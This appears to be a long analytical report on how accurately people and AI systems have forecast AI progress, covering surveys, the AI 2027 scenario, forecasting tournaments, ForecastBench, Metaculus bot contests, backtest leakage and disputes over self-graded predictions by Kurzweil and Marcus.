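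The outcome of 0.625% is an average over several months. Cotra uses December 2025 alone and puts it at 1%, but the median forecast was twice even that figure. Measured against the average, the error is only about 1.4 percentage points, but as a ratio it is larger than the revenue error. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that people picked a round number without much thought.

The question is also a poor measure of worry about AI, because someone can be anxious about AI and still tell Gallup that inflation matters more. Cotra would rather track where AI ranks among people's concerns, but doesn't know of a regular poll that asks this.

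### *AI 2027* and the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario tells one detailed story instead of giving probabilities, so a Brier score doesn't suit it. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

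When a forecast is missed, actual progress can be compared with predicted progress by the time it took or by the amount achieved by the deadline. The scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which is about a fifth of the predicted pace.

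The pace for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses. It was 1.04 against a central projection from the group's April 2025 model. It was 0.66 against the faulty curve that the group displayed with the scenario, which was the only curve readers had in 2025.

The AI Futures Project concluded that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It graded 15 predictions, grouped them into categories, and averaged the categories. Without the grouping, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%.

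The group had a good reason to prefer the lower, less flattering figure. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only 53%. The group is mainly uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI, and the seven predictions about computing power don't help answer that.

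The choice affects forecasts based on the pace. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, 32 months at 75% and 29 months at 84%. The group calculated that, at 65%, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario sets in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It expected a further delay because it thought spending on computing and staff would grow more slowly.

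A pace below 1 is also roughly what the group should have expected. *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but they considered long delays more plausible than equally large accelerations, so their median dates were later than those in the story. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this point and still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

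The pace rose during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected for three to five months. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

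In its review of 2025, the group found that AI was speeding up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. This was one of the measures that had lagged most, but in 2026 it moved ahead of the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations "haven't changed much". Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive model forecast, from August, had given this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

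If METR's figure is right, the August forecast was far off for such a short forecast. But METR gave a wide range for the overall speed-up, and it only guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the true speed-up was at the bottom of that range, the forecast was much more accurate than it seems.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI demonstrated o3. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast almost immediately. Her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were reasonably accurate, and she somewhat overestimated public concern.

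Her revenue forecast was $17 billion, barely better than the median. She had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which did come out close to $17 billion. But she didn't take credit for this, because she had reached her number by multiplying the survey's annualised baseline by a growth rate. She had rounded that baseline to $4.5 billion and expected growth of about 3.8 times. The same growth from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, so she too would still have been low, though by much less.

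Cotra noticed that her errors contradicted the common view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She thinks she made that mistake in earlier years, but she had never written down forecasts that could confirm it.

### The birthday party and the wedding

In January 2026 Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August, with help from the AI models Fable and Sol. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

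| Area | Task with 80% odds | Verdict | Task with 20% odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with two characters | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
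| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The verdicts on the party and the wedding rest on very little testing. AI seemed able to do each part of organising a party, but Cotra couldn't point to a case of an agent doing the whole job. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone publicising it. Sol doubted this, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She also thought an agent might already be able to do it, but only with more preparation and computing power than anyone wants to use for a child's party.

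She was much surer about the wedding prediction, because people would pay for an agent that could find a venue, bargain with caterers and keep a seating plan, and she was certain she would have heard about the first wedding planned this way. She expects poor reliability and judgment to cause the most problems in a project of that size.

Progress was fastest in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. When Cotra announced that her 20% forecast about a publishable paper had come true, several people objected that agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper by themselves. She now says the result is ambiguous under her original wording but that AI beat the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

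Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports this only if the grader is generous about unclear cases. She expected about five of the ten tasks to be done by 31 December (four of the easier ones and one of the harder). By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecast and the deadline had passed, so steady progress would have produced three. A strict grader would count three: Pokémon, the Olympiad problem and the visual novel. Counting one of the two unclear cases, the party and the paper, makes four, or 33% more than expected, and counting both makes five, or 67% more.

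She was reluctant to raise her forecasts of extreme events, such as the near-complete automation of AI research, just because the smaller milestones had come early. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Traders on Manifold have bet on copies of its questions, and their prices give a separate set of forecasts. The table compares some of those prices, and other forecasts for the end of 2026, with the latest values.

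| Quantity | Forecaster and date | Forecast for end of 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Cotra, January 2026 | about 80% | 94%, September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra, January 2026 | $110 billion | $100 billion without xAI, July 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 |
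| Doubling time of METR's horizon | Manifold traders, March 2026 | about 3.9 months | 4 months, November 2026 |

The Manifold figure is the midpoint of the prices on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. It looks very accurate so far, but the market will resolve using a calculation that the survey's organisers specified, which may differ from METR's own figure. A doubling time is also easier to forecast than the horizon itself, which requires the right starting point as well as a steady trend.

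Cotra's median forecast of 169 for Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks almost exactly continued the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. By March, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. This was only slightly above the trend, even though Cotra had decided during the previous two months that her forecast for time horizons was too low.

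Cotra forecast that revenue would grow about 3.6 times in 2026, slightly less than the 3.8 times she had expected for 2025. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached the total she had forecast for 2026. For public concern, she again forecast 2%, which had been too high for 2025, with a range of 1% to 7%.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Todd argues that nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had expected only 14% in 2026. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

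The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

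In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or whether progress would fall back to its older rate. Todd traces the errors to forecasts that were often halfway between the two, while the faster trend continued. Todd had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. While scores are low, a trend that takes a score from 2% to 4% will next take it to about 8%, not 6%, so straight-line forecasts quickly become too low.

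The AI Digest survey gives weaker support for a general bias. Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly, and the other two were below it. If each outcome had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. The questions were also linked, so the split is even weaker evidence.

Forecasters have also made many overestimates. They expected GPT-5 much too early, overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores twice, and expected the public to become more worried about AI than it did. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

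Reviews written before the deadline also tend to find forecasts that were too low, because a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline passes. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but that couldn't be known in October. Cotra's August review has the same weakness, since she could mark tasks as achieved early but couldn't yet rule any out.

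The forecasts of FrontierMath and revenue were still too low, since AI passed the predicted levels months before the deadlines. The direction of the errors seems to have depended on the subject and the year. For 2025, benchmark forecasts were roughly balanced between too high and too low, while revenue forecasts were much too low. For 2026, forecasts of both have mostly been too low, probably because progress sped up after many of them were made. A single acceleration can make hundreds of forecasts too low at once, so these errors don't prove that forecasters are consistently too cautious.

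Adding a fixed amount to every forecast to correct for these misses could easily lead to overestimates. After o3's surprising result, fifteen forecasters on Metaculus expected a FrontierMath score of 65.7% by the end of 2025, 25 points more than AI achieved. They also overestimated RE-Bench, forecasting a score of 1.25.

### What can volunteers' answers show?

AI Digest's respondents chose to take part, and most heard about the survey from people interested in AI and its dangers, so their median doesn't show what AI researchers or Americans in general expected. Forecasts can differ widely between groups. The respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was still higher than most forecasts from the panel Todd had joined.

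Epoch AI argues that these respondents were probably more optimistic about fast progress than almost anyone else, yet they still underestimated revenue by half. Most other people presumably underestimated it too. The argument is reasonable, but people who expect superhuman machines by 2030 don't necessarily expect high sales next year, and part of the error came from the baseline.

The same skew may explain the forecast of public concern. People who think about AI every day could easily overestimate how often other people think about it. This result shows little about how other groups would have answered, because a sample of people with no interest in AI might have said 0.5% and been nearly right.

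The AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030, and that their accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest the world is on track for it. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, so their one-year accuracy did not help settle which group was right about when human-level AI will arrive.

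People could also skip questions. The RE-Bench question got 380 answers and the revenue question got 317, but only 111 of those 317 included a usable 80% range. Only 58% of these ranges contained the true revenue. If the people who entered a range were more careful than those who didn't, the others would probably have done worse.

Recruiting 4,000 volunteers from the same newsletter's readers would have made the median vary less by chance, but it would not have fixed the largest error, because all of them would have started from the same $4.7 billion figure.

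## Do experts, superforecasters or AI systems forecast AI best?

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers, so their results can't show whether a better-chosen group would have been more accurate. Other contests have selected AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects). More recently, AI systems have competed too.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2023

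In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, but AI had nearly reached it by June 2022, with a score of 50.3%.

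On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters expected the best model to score 57.1% in the first year, but it scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether models can recognise images altered to fool them. Steinhardt said he had expected less progress than the forecasters did, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers had expected even less than he had.

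He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with other people's. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. AI experts from a separate tournament came next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, who had probably underestimated progress. The Hypermind forecasters came last because their MMLU forecasts were much too low.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

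The Forecasting Research Institute ran that separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

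| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts looked up to three years ahead. A forecaster answering the Olympiad question in mid-2024 would have had two more years of progress to go on, so the figures are weak evidence of how far off either group would be over twelve months.

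The experts gave each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Advances in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65.

Experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but there, unlike in AI, their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

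The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and the worst was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but no evidence that it beat the trend method.

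The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about the end of the century. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. Similarly, AI Digest's respondents did about equally well whether they expected human-level AI early or late.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, new questions about AI every month. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About a quarter of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

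An expert's profession makes little difference to the forecast. When the institute compared the professions in pairs, question by question, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 5%. But experts within a profession can disagree widely. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert said 60%, a quarter said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

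A 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the period, implies only about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The median expert probably thought a solution by then was even less likely, since most people would expect AI to have a better chance in later years.

The panel's median expert forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard questions for 2026 and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast was therefore equivalent to about two problems, and luck on a single problem could easily move a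 model's score by seven points.

The panel's three groups gave similar forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, from 3 to 3.5 hours. They differed more about when AI would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. At METR's recent doubling time of four months, the time horizon would grow from the 3.1 hours measured in May to more than eight hours before the end of 2026.

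On that question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over nine months, the superforecasters' average forecast of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, and the experts' by 0.20. The 2022 ranking of the two groups may therefore no longer hold.

Most of the panel's questions about 2026 can't resolve until the year is over. One is whether recent graduates and other beginners will still make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, as the median expert expects. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

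The institute also corrected its report of one of the panel's early results. The survey had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average answer was 23%, which the institute had wrongly reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030.

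A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would have answered 23%, but would have seen no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. Even the closest scenario could also be a poor match for what happened, if none came true in full. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

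### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on hundreds of questions about future events. Half come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

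By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

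The superforecasters haven't competed since July 2024, when 39 of them answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

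A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October update objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models, than to GPT-4.5.

The more serious doubt is that forecasters on ForecastBench could simply copy market prices. They can see a prediction market's price from ten days before their answers are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the site's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

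Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry, human or AI, did significantly better than the price, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, compared with 50 for answering 50% to every question.

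Those simple models couldn't search for news, so 51.5 is a low estimate of what a good system could do alone. It is still a reason for caution when forecasting next year's AI products, since many such questions have no market with enough traders for its price to be worth copying.

### Metaculus' professionals against the bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, with those of ten bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots that did best on a separate set of questions, to avoid picking ones that had merely been lucky on these 99.

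The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column converts the scores into how much more probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome. The scores are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' advantage in probability |
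|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots may have been slightly better or still several percent worse. In summer four individual professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so getting a professional-quality forecast from AI requires knowing which systems are good.

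Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions held each season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. At that point Metaculus' users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that a bot had won it, the first AI to win a seasonal Cup.

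A tournament of fifty questions leaves a lot to luck. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because an AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

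None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They reason that much of the remaining error is due to chance and can't be removed. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off near the professionals'. Alexander thinks two more years of results will settle the question.

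### Can backtests be trusted?

Live contests are slow, so developers often test forecasting systems on past events instead. In these backtests, the system uses only information from before the event. A backtest can produce thousands of results in a day, but they are valid only if no information about the outcome leaks in.

When an AI system is tested on past questions, the outcome can leak in through its training data or through a search engine that returns an article updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. One experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcomes and models that had no access to them. Developers can also try many versions of a system on the same past questions and publish the best result.

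AIA Forecaster, an AI system, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. But its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If that information revealed even a few answers, it could account for the whole lead.

More careful backtests use only events from after the model's training ended, and AI systems can do worse on them. The Financial Times tested an AI system this way on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did no better than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of decision.

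Forecasts of AI a year ahead are especially hard to backtest. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the launch announcements of 2025, with their benchmark scores. A clean test needs a model whose training ended before the forecast year began, but that model is several generations old by the time the outcomes are known. Its results would be weak evidence of how well the systems people use by then can forecast.

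### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

AI systems have done well in contests made up mostly of questions about elections, prices, wars and sport that resolve within weeks or months. The questions in Metaculus' spring contest, for example, had all resolved by May. Matching professional forecasters in these contests doesn't establish that a system can forecast the best FrontierMath score twelve months ahead.

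In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work in every other field seem to fail. He reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's agents had solved one by September. Some of the experts he consulted don't think AI forecasting has a problem, and a single forecast is weak evidence. But the superforecasters of 2022 also underestimated AI progress on all four AI results.

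A likely reason is that superforecasters are good at resisting the idea that things are about to change. This helps with most subjects, and in the 2022 tournament even a method that always predicted no change was hard to beat. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for a question such as whether a government will fall by June. But if a benchmark score has been doubling every few months, the status quo is that it keeps doubling, and a forecaster who expects the score to stay at its current level will be far too low.

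AI experts seem less prone to this mistake, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from four linked results in one tournament. Climate experts in the same tournament were less accurate than the superforecasters because they expected too much. People may choose to work on a technology because they believe in it, so their forecasts would look accurate when progress is fast but too optimistic when it is slow.

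The panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Many of the superforecasters added that an early AI win wouldn't mean much, because the human score was frozen and, with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass it by luck.

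The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the linear trend in the models' scores, which gave parity in June 2026 on data questions, August on market questions and November overall. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May and passed their score on market questions at the end of June. Beating the superforecasters is harder than matching them, and the July results were more consistent with a tie. Even so, the linear extrapolation came much closer than the median forecast of any group on the panel.

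## Can forecasters grade their own predictions fairly?

People who publish yearly predictions about AI usually grade their own. ForecastBench grades forecasts against statistics and market outcomes, but a writer who predicted that AI agents would be unreliable has no official figure to check and has a reputation to protect. Outsiders have regraded some of these predictions, and their scores can be less than half the forecasters' own.

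### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. They looked a decade ahead, but the same arguments about grading arise in one-year reviews. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim that 127 of 147, or 86%, were correct.

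Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, listed 172 statements from the book and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, working through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side.

Part of the gap could come from how the graders counted. Combining several claims into one prediction, or splitting one prediction into several, can change the success rate. Kurzweil's own count changed during 2010. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie reproduces an earlier tally in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

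But counting can't explain most of the difference. Even if Armstrong had split some of Kurzweil's 147 predictions to get 172, and all 25 extra statements were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still make up 74% of the total. Removing the 12 "essentially correct" ones would lower this to 67%, which is 25 points above the volunteers' figure. The rest of the gap must come from how people read the predictions, or from what they knew about the technology of 2009.

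Kurzweil often read his own predictions loosely when he graded them. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, which helped him conclude that most portable computers had no keyboard. Rennie objects that loose readings leave very little to predict. In 2005 Kurzweil had said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, this was false, and if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do some of a computer's work, it was already true when he said it.

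Kurzweil was also relaxed about dates. By "essentially correct" he meant that a prediction would come true within a few years of 2009. He defended this by citing his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it is human, before the end of 2029. If a computer first does so in 2033, Kapor wins, but Kurzweil thinks his vision of the future will still have been right. That is a reasonable defence of a long-range vision, but the same leeway would make a one-year forecast nearly impossible to fail, because a product could arrive three years late and the forecast would still count as correct.

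The outside graders may have been too harsh. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that most misreadings of a prediction will make it look false, and that volunteers may not know about the newest products. Kurzweil also fairly complained about critics who grade only the predictions they dislike. One of them had listed only eight of 147 predictions, five as failures and three as successes. Luu gave Kurzweil just 7% in *futurist predictions*, but graded a different set of predictions, taken from Wikipedia.

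### How much do outside graders agree?

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book. Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 statements. About 24% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and about half were plain "false".

The volunteers agreed with each other moderately well. The standard deviation of their ratings for a statement averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed and 2 that half chose "true" and half "false". They all agreed on five statements, all of them false, including one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images shown directly to the eye.

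The graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student not having a computer was "rarely an issue". The prediction doesn't specify how rare "rarely" is, or whether it covers students in poor countries. A forecaster who grades such a statement alone will probably choose the favourable reading without noticing another.

The best-rated statement was that a human underclass would still exist. Armstrong defended it as less obvious than it looks, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Still, it shows that an easy prediction can earn as much credit as a difficult one. In the 2009 set, Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true. Splitting the sentence therefore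 gave Kurzweil one success out of two, for predicting little change in local roads.

A prediction's grade can also depend on when it is graded. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but became true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices.

### Seven out of seven, or three and a quarter?

Marcus made seven short predictions about AI in a March 2024 post. The following January, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which was still unreleased. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7.

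| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage over rivals) | 0.8 | Competition was close, but the leading companies stayed the same |
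| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Models still invented facts |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were adopting AI faster than almost any earlier technology |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Profits were very large, above all at Nvidia |

Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable". He conceded that 7 to 10 models was an underestimate, but said that there had been only about two when he made the prediction and that his number had surprised people. He was most annoyed about GPT-5. He wrote that nearly everyone had thought it was imminent and that he had received no credit for explicitly predicting otherwise. He also said that many companies had only tried AI rather than adopted it, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits.

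The GPT-5 prediction was bolder than you would think from Habryka's zero, because Manifold's traders had expected the model to come out before 2025, with odds above even. But Marcus had put GPT-5 in brackets to explain "no massive advance", and other models could make that claim false. Habryka relied partly on o3, which he thought had finished training in 2024. This is doubtful, because OpenAI later released a different o3. But the case for a massive advance doesn't depend on o3, because customers could use its predecessor, o1, in 2024.

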